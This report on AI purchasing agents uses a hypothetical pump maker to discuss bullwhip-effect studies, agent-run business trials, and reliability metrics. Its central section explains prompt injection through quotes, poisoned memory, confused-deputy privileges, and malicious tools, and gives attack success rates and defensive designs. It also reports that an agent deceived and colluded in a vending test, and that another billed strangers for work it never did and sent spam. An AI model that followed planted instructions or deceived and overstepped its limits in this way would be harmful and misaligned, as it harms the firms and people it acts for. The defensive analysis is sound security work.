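Random errors in the agents' own orders still add up. If each tier's target stock varies randomly with variance σ², the decision-driven variance at the factory is at least about 8σ², even when Γ is close to 1. Each of the four tiers contributes 2σ², because an order that is five cases too large this week leads to one that is five too small the next. The proof allows negative orders and assumes that errors are independent. Language models also don't follow this formula, so the result shows only how such errors could accumulate. It suggests that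 the usual remedies for the bullwhip effect, such as smoother forecasts and shared demand data, would solve only part of the problem.

### Why voting did not help

A common remedy for random output is to ask the model the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues did this for every order, with 10 samples and then with 100. Orders still varied widely between runs, and some were still extreme. Taking the median instead gave similar results.

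Voting removes random errors when the model usually makes the right decision, but it can't help much when the model treats stock in transit inconsistently. For example, the pump maker's agent might order nothing in about half its samples, because 200 seals are already coming, and order another 200 in the other half, because the shelf looks empty. A vote of 100 samples can then go either way, and the two results would leave the firm in quite different positions the following week. Long and colleagues therefore blame the model's learned ordering policy, which overreacts to backlogs and neglects goods in transit.

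### Spending caps and training

If the policy is at fault, a firm can change it or limit the damage. Long and colleagues tried both with Qwen-3 4B in the 25-week game.

| Qwen-3 4B | Mean cost | Coefficient of variation | Highest cost in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Spending cap | About 22% lower | 12% | About 45% lower |
| Shared training | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

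The cap limited the agents' total spending to twice total customer demand. It halved the relative variation between runs by stopping only the largest orders, without improving the agents' judgement. A firm can use it with a closed commercial model because it doesn't require access to the model's internals.

The result probably somewhat overstates how well the cap would work for the pump maker, because the researchers knew the total demand when they set it and the pump maker has only a forecast. A cap set too high will rarely stop anything, and one set too low will prevent the agent from responding when a customer really does double its order.

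An earlier budget test in the same paper, using a 20-week game, showed a much smaller benefit for Qwen. Giving each agent a fixed budget cut costs by 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, 39% for the older GPT-4o mini and 25% for GPT-5 mini, but only 3% for Qwen. The shorter game gives instability less time to build up. The paper's list of results also labels the Qwen model in that game as Qwen2.5 3B, so the two tests may have used different Qwen models.

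Training one shared model on the decisions of all four tiers brought the lowest cost. The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and becomes more likely to repeat the more successful ones. The training software ran batches of complete games with invented demand. It compared the costs that followed each decision with those that followed the same tier's decision in the same week of the other games, and adjusted the model towards the cheaper choices. Afterwards each tier ran its own copy, which saw only that tier's stock and orders. No order in the test games reached 100 cases, even without a cap, and adding a cap improved the results only slightly.

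Long and colleagues also trained four separate models, one per tier, each on its own tier's costs. These agents did worse than the untrained ones and still placed extreme orders late in the game. The researchers conclude that agents can't learn to coordinate from local costs alone. That may be right, but the benefit of shared training may have come largely from pooling the experience of all four tiers in one model. The best of the four scoring methods they tried in the shared training, which they used for the main results, also scored each agent on its own later costs.

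Either explanation is a problem for industry. A company that owns several warehouses could train one model for all of them, but the pump maker would have to pool data with its foundry and seal supplier, which negotiate prices with it and have good reasons to keep their costs secret.

Other changes had less predictable effects. Telling the agents current customer demand cut costs by 7% to 38% for every model that Long and colleagues tested this way. Adding five weeks of demand history and an analysis of its volatility helped GPT-4o mini a great deal, but more advanced models did worse with it than with current demand alone. Changing the stated goal from minimising total costs to minimising a weighted average of backlog and holding costs cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 44%. Long and colleagues call the effect on advanced models negligible, but their figures show that costs rose by 22% for GPT-5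 mini and 70% for Qwen. A purchasing department that revises its agent's instructions after a successful trial could easily make the agent worse without noticing.

### Do newer models still do this?

The Beer Game is a limited test because it has one product, no competitors and a very simple pattern of demand. The use of students is a less serious limitation, since earlier studies that Long and colleagues cite found that experienced managers play about as well as students. The choice of models matters more than the use of students, because all of the models were small or already old by late 2026.

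Joo and colleagues tested newer models in November 2026: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. Their chain also has four tiers, but a port lies between the overseas factory and an importer, and the agents order daily. In normal weather, the classical bullwhip effect disappeared for all four models, with orders at every tier varying less than customer demand. However, the conditions were easier than in Long's game, because the agents knew the distribution of demand, which never shifted, and were instructed to minimize the cost of the whole chain.

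Joo and colleagues also compared the agents with an order-up-to rule, which each day orders just enough to bring stock on hand and on the way, minus any backlog, up to a fixed target. The chains run by Terra, Sol, Opus and Sonnet cost 4%, 16%, 44% and 77% more than the chain run by this rule. All four cost less than a chain run by a rule fitted to the orders of Sterman's human players. This supports using a fixed reorder rule for the pump maker's routine orders.

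In the simulation, adjusting orders for a typhoon warning saved little, although the ability to read such warnings seems a good reason to use an agent instead of a formula. After a warning on day 11, the port has a 50% chance of closing on day 17. An update on day 15 raises the chance to 70% or lowers it to 30%. Goods take four days to arrive, so once the warning is out, only the importer's orders on days 11 and 12 can arrive before a closure. The order-up-to rule did best when it raised the importer's target stock by half the expected shortage, which saved only about 1% of the chain's cost.

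Three of the four agents ordered more extra units than a rule that stocked up for the full expected shortage. Sol ordered 1.8 times as many, Sonnet 2.4 times and Opus 3.3 times, while Terra ordered about the same number. The warnings raised average costs in all four chains, but only the increases for Opus and Sonnet were large and consistent enough to rule out chance. Sonnet's increase was about six times what the typhoon would have cost a chain run by the order-up-to rule.

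Sonnet's chain lost the most even though Opus over-ordered by more, and the supply line again seems to be the reason. Joo and colleagues estimated that Terra, Sol and Opus gave goods already on the way 47% to 90% as much weight as goods in stock. Sonnet gave them at most 27% as much, less than Sterman's players (34%). Sonnet's importer also ordered more while the port was closed and nothing could get through. Meanwhile, Sonnet's wholesaler, which the port does not supply directly, was stocking up and draining the importer's stock. According to Joo and colleagues, *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) had already found that language-model agents undercount the supply line as people do.

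This experiment is small, with 10 demand paths and models set to a low level of reasoning. The researchers sampled each decision only once, so they can't separate randomness in the agents from differences in demand, and therefore can't tell whether agent bullwhip persists in newer models.

In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) put three small models from late 2026 in charge of four companies for 12 periods, then reran two of the models with the same demand and prompts. In one game with GPT-6 Luna, the supplier at the top of the chain had an order variance 8 times that of customer demand, and in the rerun it was 134 times. Both runs included the same fire at the supplier's plant, and no technical faults affected either, so the difference came from the model's random sampling. The study used only three demand paths, but the result agrees with Long's finding that identical games can produce very different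 results.

Some of the swings arose more simply, from agents ordering in bursts despite steady demand. One retailer run by Luna faced demand of about 12 units and ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12, 0. The game had no fixed charge per delivery that would justify large, occasional orders.

Amar also found a technical fault unrelated to the agents' judgement. In her first round, 22 of the 288 requests to the DeepSeek model failed, and the game's software recorded each failure as an order of zero. In a later round, seven requests failed because the model used its entire output allowance on hidden reasoning before giving an answer. At the pump maker, such a failure would look as if the agent had decided no seals were needed.

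### Running a whole business

Ordering is only part of purchasing, and 25 simulated weeks is short. In longer tests, agents have to find suppliers, negotiate, set prices and keep track of deliveries. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) put agents in charge of a simulated vending machine. Some runs went very well, but every model had runs that collapsed. Typically the agent treated an order as delivered when it hadn't arrived, then got stuck repeating irrelevant actions or gave up. Performance usually stalled well after the agent's memory had filled, so full memory was not the cause.

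The best recent models have largely overcome this. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It faces late deliveries, suppliers that go out of business and suppliers that try to cheat it. GPT-6 Astra ranked first with an average of $15,515 (± $1,074) over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 (± $2,094). The leading models kept using their tools at a steady rate all year and found goods at good prices.

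A higher average did not always mean steadier earnings. GPT-5.6 Terra earned less than half as much as Astra, but with a spread of only 373 dollars. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models also play the suppliers in the Vending-Bench tests, so some of the spread may come from differences in the suppliers' answers rather than from the agents. The tests score only the bank balance, so a good result can hide bad conduct. According to LampLighter's *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine* (2026), TechCrunch reported in July 2026 that Opus 5 had lied and colluded to achieve what was then the top result.

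Trials with real customers reveal problems that simulations leave out. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office run by "Claudius", a modified version of Claude. The shop lost money in the first phase, and Anthropic concluded that "we would not hire Claudius". For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave the agent a customer database and access to the purchase price of each item. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

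One of the most useful changes was a procedure that required Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which set targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%. But the manager approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop more per sale than discounts did. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses. The pump maker should therefore expect little from using a second copy of its purchasing agent as a reviewer, for much the same reason that 100 votes from one model did not steady orders in the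 Beer Game.

Even the improved shop still needed people to catch its mistakes. An employee asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions to be bought in January. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also never had access to a payment system, so a person had to be involved in every purchase. The second phase's profits are therefore evidence of how agents perform under human supervision.

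Trials with less supervision went worse. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports on seven agents that each received 300 dollars, an unlocked computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing. After email providers blocked its messages, one agent, running Qwen 3.8, billed strangers more than 12,000 dollars for work it never did. Another collected about 780 addresses of job seekers and sent them spam. Nearly all the agents chose to spend most of their time in sleep mode, one of them for more than 40 hours straight. Nobody had tricked the agents, but their instruction contained only a goal and not the limits that a human employee would take for granted.

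Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* set clearer rules, including a ban on unsolicited sales messages. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with 1,000 dollars per business and no human help. All 15 lost money. Astra came first with an average loss of 89 dollars and no sales, which shows how an agent can do well on a measure of losses by doing very little. Few new businesses turn a profit in 77 hours, though, so the result reflects the length of the test more than the agents' ability to run a firm.

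Agents have run physical shops for longer, but the results are mixed and mostly anecdotal. In May 2026 PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* gave a favourable early account of a Stockholm café whose agent had a lease, a budget and full authority over operations. In September Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a reporter's account of a shop that had no customers and was losing money fast. Neither business had a similar human-run shop for comparison, and cafés and new shops often fail under human management too.

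Mistakes can also do more harm in a pump factory than in a café or vending machine business. A shop that runs out of drinks loses an afternoon's sales, but a missing seal can stop an assembly line. Few published industrial trials measure how often agents cause such stoppages, so for now manufacturers have to infer the risk from games, simulations and small shops, or measure it on their own orders.

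## How can outsiders turn a supply-chain agent against its owner?

The agents in the Beer Game over-ordered, and some in the vending tests lost track of deliveries, even though no one was trying to mislead them. An outsider who wants to mislead a purchasing agent has many chances, because much of the agent's job is reading what outsiders send. It opens quotes, invoices and emails, looks up old records, uses tools that other companies wrote, and may have to bargain with a supplier's agent. An attacker who can influence any of these may be able to spend the pump maker's money without breaking into its network.

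### Quotes, invoices and emails

An attacker can plant instructions in text the agent will read, such as a supplier's quote. Specialists call this "indirect" prompt injection because the attacker never talks to the agent. An invoice could contain an instruction to change a supplier's bank details, and an email could contain one to forward a competitor's prices. Anyone who can email the purchasing department or edit a web page the agent consults can try this, not just suppliers.

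*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a real weakness of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's emails and documents. A specially written email could lead the assistant to expose sensitive data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak. The pump maker's agent sees every supplier's prices, which are similarly valuable, so an attacker might want it to email out those prices rather than change its orders.

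### Why prompt injection is hard to remove

The firm's standing instructions, the buyer's request and the supplier's quote all reach the model in one long prompt, and the model uses all of it to choose its next tool call. The software around the model can put labels around the quote, and developers train models to give the firm's instructions priority. But the model has learned to follow the labels only from examples, and this training can fail on wording unlike anything it included.

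Database programmers faced a similar problem when attackers typed commands into web forms. They largely solved it by sending their own commands separately from the customer's text, so that the database never executes the text. This solution isn't available for a language model, because it receives instructions and outside text in the same input.

Developers also can't simply train a model to ignore every instruction in a document. A genuine quote may include a request to put a reference number on the order, which the agent should usually follow, but it should not follow a request in the same quote to discard the other offers. Both are polite requests from the same supplier in the same file, and they differ in whether the pump maker would want the agent to follow them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the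 problem may never go away completely.

### How often attacks succeed

Early tests used fixed attack texts, which had stopped working on the leading models by mid-2025. The models' success against these texts was misleading, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a 2026 Google DeepMind report by Kurakin, Karande and colleagues. Nasr and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that real attackers can study a defence and adapt to it. When Nasr's team adapted its attacks to 12 well-known defences, the attacks' success rate rose from nearly 0% to over 90%.

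People can also adapt their attacks, as they did in a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, gave no sign of it in its final message. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Robustness depended more on a model's family and training than on its general ability, as Zou and colleagues also found in an earlier competition in 2025.

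The results are more relevant to purchasing because the attacks had to be hidden. A buyer who read only the agent's closing message would have missed every successful attack, which is another reason to check the order in the ERP system.

The competition was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the success rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. But a rate per attempt can make a model look safer than it is. Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, yet participants found at least one working attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios. Successes kept accumulating at a roughly steady pace, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

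The models in the competition are now old, but Anthropic has published figures for several later ones. VentureBeat reported those for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and later covered Opus 4.8, and The Decoder reported on Opus 5.

| Claude model and setting | Extent of the test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, restricted programming environment | 200 attempts | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen | One attempt | 17.8% |
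| Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen | Up to 200 attempts | 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards |
| Opus 4.8, programming | One attempt | 7.03%, or 2.09% with extra safeguards |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's general test | 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan's general test | 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Opus 5, web browsing | 129 scenarios | 0% |

Opus 5 is a real improvement over Opus 4.8 on Gray Swan's test. Most of the other rows can't be compared with one another, but they show how much a result depends on where the agent works and how many attempts the attacker gets. A firm that read only the first row would badly misjudge what Opus 4.6 could withstand on an ordinary office computer.

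*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested attacks planted in supplier documents that a model uses to prepare compliance paperwork. The attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% against the much older GPT-4o, and 84% to 90% against three small models that anyone can download. Against Sonnet 5, attempts to override its instructions succeeded 0% of the time and attempts to extract data 2%, so other kinds of attack must account for most of its failures. The documents were synthetic, and real ones may be messier.

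Kurakin and colleagues provide the most recent evidence, from November 2026. They built 100 scenarios in which the planted text asks for a harmless action unrelated to the user's task. In one, an agent booking a tutoring session is told to record someone's vital signs. The researchers chose harmless actions because a model that rejects an instruction to steal passwords may do so because it recognises theft, which is little evidence that it can ignore planted instructions in general.

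That choice makes the study unusually relevant to the pump maker. An order for 200 seals from supplier B looks normal, and knowledge of computer crime won't help the model detect that a planted sentence caused it.

The researchers used AI agents to search for attacks that worked, and could reliably make models follow planted instructions, even models that had seemed robust in public tests. Every model they attacked became less resistant as the attacking agents became more capable. They had switched off the separate protections that surround Gemini in Google's products, so the results describe the models alone. The downloadable models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash did especially badly despite high scores on tests of ability. Manufacturers that want to keep their data private by running a model on their own computers may therefore have to use one that is easier to fool.

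Security evidence can also go out of date when reliability evidence doesn't. If the pump maker changes nothing about its agent or its orders, last year's error rate on honest quotes is still informative, but the resistance to attack measured last year may not be, because attackers now have better models.

Even a low attack success rate offers limited protection. If each malicious document had an independent 0.5% chance of success, there would be about a 39% chance that at least one of 100 would succeed. A hundred strange quotes would probably attract attention, but an attacker can test attacks beforehand on another copy of the same commercial model. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 in the competition also worked on each of the other models, with success rates from 44% to 81%.

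### Poisoned memory and records

Many agents keep notes between tasks or search a store of old documents, and the scaffolding adds what they find to the prompt. An attacker who gets a false statement into these notes or documents can influence decisions long after the original message has disappeared from view.

Suppose supplier C writes in an email that the pump maker's management has exempted it from competitive quotes. The agent doesn't act on this, but it saves the summary "Supplier C: no competing quotes needed." Two months later, it looks up supplier C and finds what appears to be the firm's own rule. Nothing in the summary shows that the claim came from an outsider, and deleting the email would not remove the summary.

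The firm can reduce the risk by recording where every note came from and treating anything derived from an outsider's message as an unverified claim, even after the agent has summarised it repeatedly. Rules about suppliers belong in a record that only authorised employees can change. The firm can also set notes from correspondence to expire, although the agent then loses useful knowledge, such as which supplier tends to deliver late.

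### Excess privileges and misplaced trust

The harm a planted instruction can do depends on what the agent is allowed to do. In the procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, the organisation gave the agent broad access to reduce friction and reviewed its permissions only when it first deployed the agent. Over time, other agents came to rely on the procurement agent's output.

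The guidance calls the attacker's use of this agent a "confused deputy" pattern, in which someone with few rights gets a trusted program with many rights to act for them. The insider who had an update agent delete the firewall logs used the same pattern. The pump maker can block such requests if the scaffolding passes on the requester's identity and the ERP system checks both that identity and the agent's account. A warehouse worker who isn't allowed to buy anything could not then order a forklift battery through the agent.

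Trust between agents creates a similar problem. If a planning agent sends word that production needs 800 seals and the purchasing agent accepts the figure without checking it, an attacker needs to manipulate only the planning agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents identify themselves to each other with cryptographic keys and that firms keep a register of trusted agents. These measures stop an impostor from posing as the planning agent, but the firm also needs a separate check against the production schedule because the genuine planning agent could pass on a false number.

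### Negotiation with another agent

A supplier's agent may not need hidden text to exploit the pump maker's agent, since the purpose of a negotiation is to influence the other side. Suppose the purchasing agent may pay up to 14 euros per seal and the supplier would accept 12. A human sales representative who kept asking about the budget would soon annoy the buyer, but the supplier's agent can ask in a hundred different ways with almost no effort. It can also invent a deadline or a rival customer. If the purchasing agent reveals its limit, the supplier will probably no longer accept 12 euros.

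Human negotiators also bluff, but a trick that works on a popular commercial model may work against every customer whose agent uses that model. The supplier's agent may use such tactics without being asked to. Opus 5 reportedly lied and colluded in the vending machine test, which scored agents only on their bank balance.

One remedy is to keep the price limit out of the agent's prompt and have ordinary software check each offer against it. But if that software automatically accepts any offer up to 14 euros, a supplier that starts at 20 and lowers its price in small steps will still sell at 14. The firm therefore also needs competing quotes and a cap on the number of offers it will consider.

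### Components that change after approval

An attacker can also reach the agent through the software components it relies on, such as a plug-in or a tool server (a program, often on another company's computers, that carries out tool calls). The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that criminals may publish malicious tools under names that resemble legitimate ones. They add that agents are more likely to choose tools with persuasive descriptions, so a dishonest description can lead an agent to use a malicious tool.

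A tool may also be harmless when the firm approves it and become malicious later. The guidance describes a customer support agent with a scheduling component from another company. The organisation gives the component broad access at start-up without a thorough review. After an attacker compromises the component, the agent still relies on the old authorisation and can use account functions that should require a new check for each request. The attacker then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

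*AI-Assisted Commit Enables North Korean Malware Attack on Crypto Trading Agent* (2026), a machine-written summary in the OECD's incident monitor, describes a real case in which Anthropic's Claude Opus helped write a code change that added a malicious software package to an autonomous trading agent. The malware, which the summary links to a North Korean group, enabled the theft of cryptocurrency and sensitive data.

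Two common safeguards are digital signatures and software bills of materials. A signature lets the pump maker verify that a particular publisher released a file and that nobody has altered it since. A bill of materials lists the components in a product, so if researchers discover a flaw in a component, the firm can check within minutes whether its agent contains that component.

Neither safeguard can establish that a component is harmless. A publisher can sign malicious code, either knowingly or because an attacker has broken into its systems. A complete bill of materials for the trading agent would have listed the bad package, but this would have helped only if someone already knew it was bad. Likewise, a signature can confirm that a downloaded model is the one its developer released, but not whether the training data taught the model to favour a particular supplier.

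Signatures are even less useful for services that run elsewhere. Suppose the pump maker approves a signed connector to an online supplier directory. The signature covers only the connector on the firm's own computers, so the directory's owner can still change what the server sends back at any time. The guidance recommends that the firm keep an approved list of tools and versions, check it regularly, and validate what the tools return. For a remote service, validating the returned data matters more than the list, because the firm may have no way of knowing that the version has changed.

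### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and one of the firm's own AI tools was among the things they used. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, summarises Binance's account:

- In June, an engineer who worked on the company's wallets (the systems that hold its cryptocurrency) clicked on a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed his credentials, but the attackers had already learned what he and his colleagues did.
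- In September, a fake recruiter approached a second engineer, who downloaded a job "assignment" containing malware onto his work computer.
- On 20 October, the attackers used that computer to reach an internal AI tool, and through it compromised the computers of the first engineer and a third. The first engineer's machine held a token, or digital key, that allowed its holder to deploy software.
- On 29 October, they logged on to the third engineer's computer, used the stolen credentials to deploy their own software, and emptied the first wallets within minutes.

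The FBI blamed a North Korean group for the Binance hack. North Korea denies it (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). About $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who heads the security company Cybore, argues that the new element was the victim's AI and that the attackers needed none of their own. Every other step used familiar methods, such as a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software. "None of it required a model," he said. Segal's company sells a system that detects suspicious activity in video calls, so he has a commercial interest in fake interviews, but his reading fits Binance's account well.

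Neither Muncaster nor Constantin explains how the attackers used the AI tool. The attackers may have fooled its model with planted instructions, or they may have used the access it already had. The theft is therefore poor evidence about prompt injection but much better evidence about privileges, because the attackers reached two colleagues' computers through a tool that one engineer could use. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026) reports that, according to Binance's co-chief executive, the company had loosened some permissions during its AI push. The organisation in the Five Eyes procurement scenario made the same kind of mistake.

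### Limiting the damage when the model fails

The simplest defence is to warn the model about planted instructions. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models, many of them small or old, on long programming tasks with attacks hidden in files and program output. On a set of particularly effective attacks, stricter instructions cut the success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. When separate programs screened text for harmful content instead, about 44% of attacks still succeeded. The stricter instructions also reduced how much legitimate work some models completed, by amounts that varied considerably between models.

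A success rate of 14.3% is still far too high for an agent that can spend money, so the firm also needs a design that holds up when the model follows a planted instruction. Kurakin and colleagues name CaMeL and FIDES as examples of agent designs that use principles from system security. A common principle is to decide what the agent will do before it reads anything from an outsider. The pump maker could apply it to the seal order as follows:

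1. A planning model sees only the buyer's request. It writes a fixed plan: get quotes from approved suppliers, choose the lowest price with delivery in five weeks or less, and order 200 seals.
2. A reading model without any tools opens each quote separately and fills in a form with the price, minimum order and lead time.
3. Ordinary software checks the forms, compares them and carries out the plan.

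If one quote states that the firm has withdrawn all other offers, the reading model may treat this as true and fill in that form wrongly. But the model can't discard the other quotes, because it never receives them, and it can't place an order. Dziemian and colleagues likewise call for designs that keep untrusted text from controlling an agent's actions, because some attacks in their competition worked on many models and tasks with hardly any changes.

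This protects the agent's choice of actions but doesn't ensure that the data is true. A supplier can still promise delivery in four weeks and take nine. If the plan is to pay whatever bank account appears on the invoice, a forger can get paid without any prompt injection, so the account number has to come from the firm's own verified records.

The design also makes the agent less useful. The form has no field for news such as supplier A's August closure, so that information is lost. The firm can add a field for closures, but it can't do the same for events it hasn't anticipated.

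The pump maker can measure how much the separation reduces the agent's performance by running the same honest tasks with and without it. Suppose the original agent handles 285 of 300 past orders correctly and the new design handles 270. Buyers would then have to take over 15 more orders in every 300, which is five hours of work at twenty minutes each. The firm should run this test with its own model and orders, because the results from *INFUSE* suggest that a defence's effect on one model's performance is a poor guide to its effect on another's.

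Least privilege, which means giving each agent only the access it needs, limits what an attacker can still do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using separate agents for reading and acting, with strict boundaries between them, and checking each request instead of deciding once at start-up. At the pump maker, the agent that reads email would have no access to orders, and the one that places orders would have no access to payments. A policy enforcement point, a program outside the agent that can refuse its actions, could make these checks.

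The agencies also advise firms to replace permanent passwords and keys with credentials that expire when the job is done. The pump maker might issue one that is valid for ten minutes and a single order of up to 2,400 euros. A thief who found it the next day could not use it. At Binance, the attackers compromised the wallet engineers' computers nine days before the theft, so a token that expired quickly might have been useless by then. But because they controlled the computers, they might have been able to request a new one.

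Short-lived credentials also don't help if the agent acts on a planted instruction while its credential is still valid. Even with all these limits in place, an attacker might get the pump maker to order 160 seals at 15 euros each instead of the 200 at 12 euros it wanted. Both orders total 2,400 euros, so the spending limit would not catch the change, but comparing the order with the buyer's request would.

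## How is an agent's reliability measured?

If the pump maker's agent handles 285 of 300 past orders correctly, its average success rate is 95%. Most published tests of agents report this kind of average, usually from one run of each task. It doesn't show whether the agent fails on the same orders every time or on different ones, which a firm needs to know before it can plan around the failures.

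Two agents can both average 80% on the same ten tasks but fail in different ways. The steady agent always solves the same eight and fails the other two, so the pump maker can find out which two kinds of order cause trouble and give those to a buyer. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of solving each task on every attempt, so the pump maker can't pick out the orders to give to a buyer, because any of them might go wrong.

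Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference with a score called outcome consistency. They run every task several times and calculate

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(2\hat{p}_t - 1\right)^2$$

where T is the number of tasks and p̂<sub>t</sub> is the share of runs of task t that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all its runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if exactly half succeed. The steady agent therefore scores 1. The erratic agent scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, given enough runs.

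Two older measures are based on repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed.

| Averaged over the ten tasks | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| At least one success in five attempts (pass@5) | 80% | 99.97% |
| Five successes in five attempts (pass^5) | 80% | 33% |

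On any single task, the steady agent's chance of five successes in a row is either 1 or 0. Pass@5 makes the erratic agent look better, which is fair if a programmer can try five versions of a program and keep the one that works. A purchasing agent usually gets one attempt per order, so pass^5 is closer to what the pump maker cares about. Pass^5 also has an advantage over outcome consistency, which would give a perfect score to an agent that fails every task every time.

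The number of runs also affects the score. With only five runs per task, the erratic agent would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, because a few runs often agree by chance. Rabanser's group chose to describe the runs it observed without correcting for this.

According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the group's online table of results, the earlier formula used in the preprint had a worse problem, because it gave zero to every task on which the runs disagreed, even if four out of five succeeded. The outcome consistency of 30% to 75% that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan announced in *New Paper* was therefore the share of tasks on which every run had the same result. Four readers noticed the mistake, and the figures below use the corrected formula.

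### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

Rabanser and colleagues took their framework from aviation, nuclear power, car making and other fields where failures can kill people. Besides good average performance, engineers in these fields want a system to behave the same way each time, cope with imperfect conditions, fail in foreseeable ways, and do limited damage when it fails. The framework turns these concerns into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

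Consistency covers an agent's trajectory and its use of resources as well as its results. Suppose the purchasing agent checks stock, checks the forecast, requests quotes and places an order. On a second run it checks the forecast before the stock. The two runs score 1 for the mix of actions, which is identical, but only 0.5 for order, because turning one sequence into the other takes two changes in four steps. The seals arrive either way, but the difference would annoy an auditor who has to review hundreds of trajectories. Princeton University's *Methodology* compares only successful runs in its trajectory scores, since failed runs may differ for unrelated reasons.

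Resource consistency depends on how much an agent's cost, time and number of calls vary from run to run. A score of 0.69 means the typical spread is about 37% of the average, which makes budgeting difficult.

Robustness is accuracy under altered conditions divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{altered}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{normal}}},\ 1\right)$$

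Robustness is calculated separately for technical faults, changes in data formats and tool interfaces, and reworded instructions. An agent that gets 80% of tasks right normally and 60% when users phrase their requests differently has a prompt robustness of 0.75 (60% divided by 80%).

Predictability depends on whether the agent's confidence is informative. After each task, the researchers ask the agent how confident it is that it succeeded. They compare its answer, c, with the result, y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

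$$P_{\text{Brier}} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

This score combines calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated confidence matches the actual success rate, so an agent that reports 90% confidence is right about 90% of the time. Discrimination means that the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. It is measured as the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so assigning confidence at random gives 0.5.

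An agent's confidence scores can be well calibrated and still not help a buyer decide which orders to check. If the pump maker's agent succeeds on 80% of orders and reports 80% confidence after every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but a buyer with time to check only a tenth of the orders can't use the scores to choose which ones.

Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" for the frequency and severity of rule violations, such as refunding too much money or changing a booking without permission. This overlaps more with policy compliance than with functional safety. Their score is

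$$R_{\text{safety}} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times E(\text{severity} \mid \text{violation})$$

with a severity of 0.25 for a low violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one.

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers leave safety out because rare disasters would barely affect an average. They would treat safety as a hard constraint, so good scores elsewhere couldn't offset any decline in it.

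That is the right decision, but the safety score is also an average and has the same weakness. An agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of its tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits a trivial violation in 4% of its tasks. At 50,000 orders a year, the pump maker would have 500 severe violations with the first agent and 2,000 trivial ones with the second, and it should much prefer the second. A firm should therefore look at the number of severe violations before the score.

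### Testing 15 models

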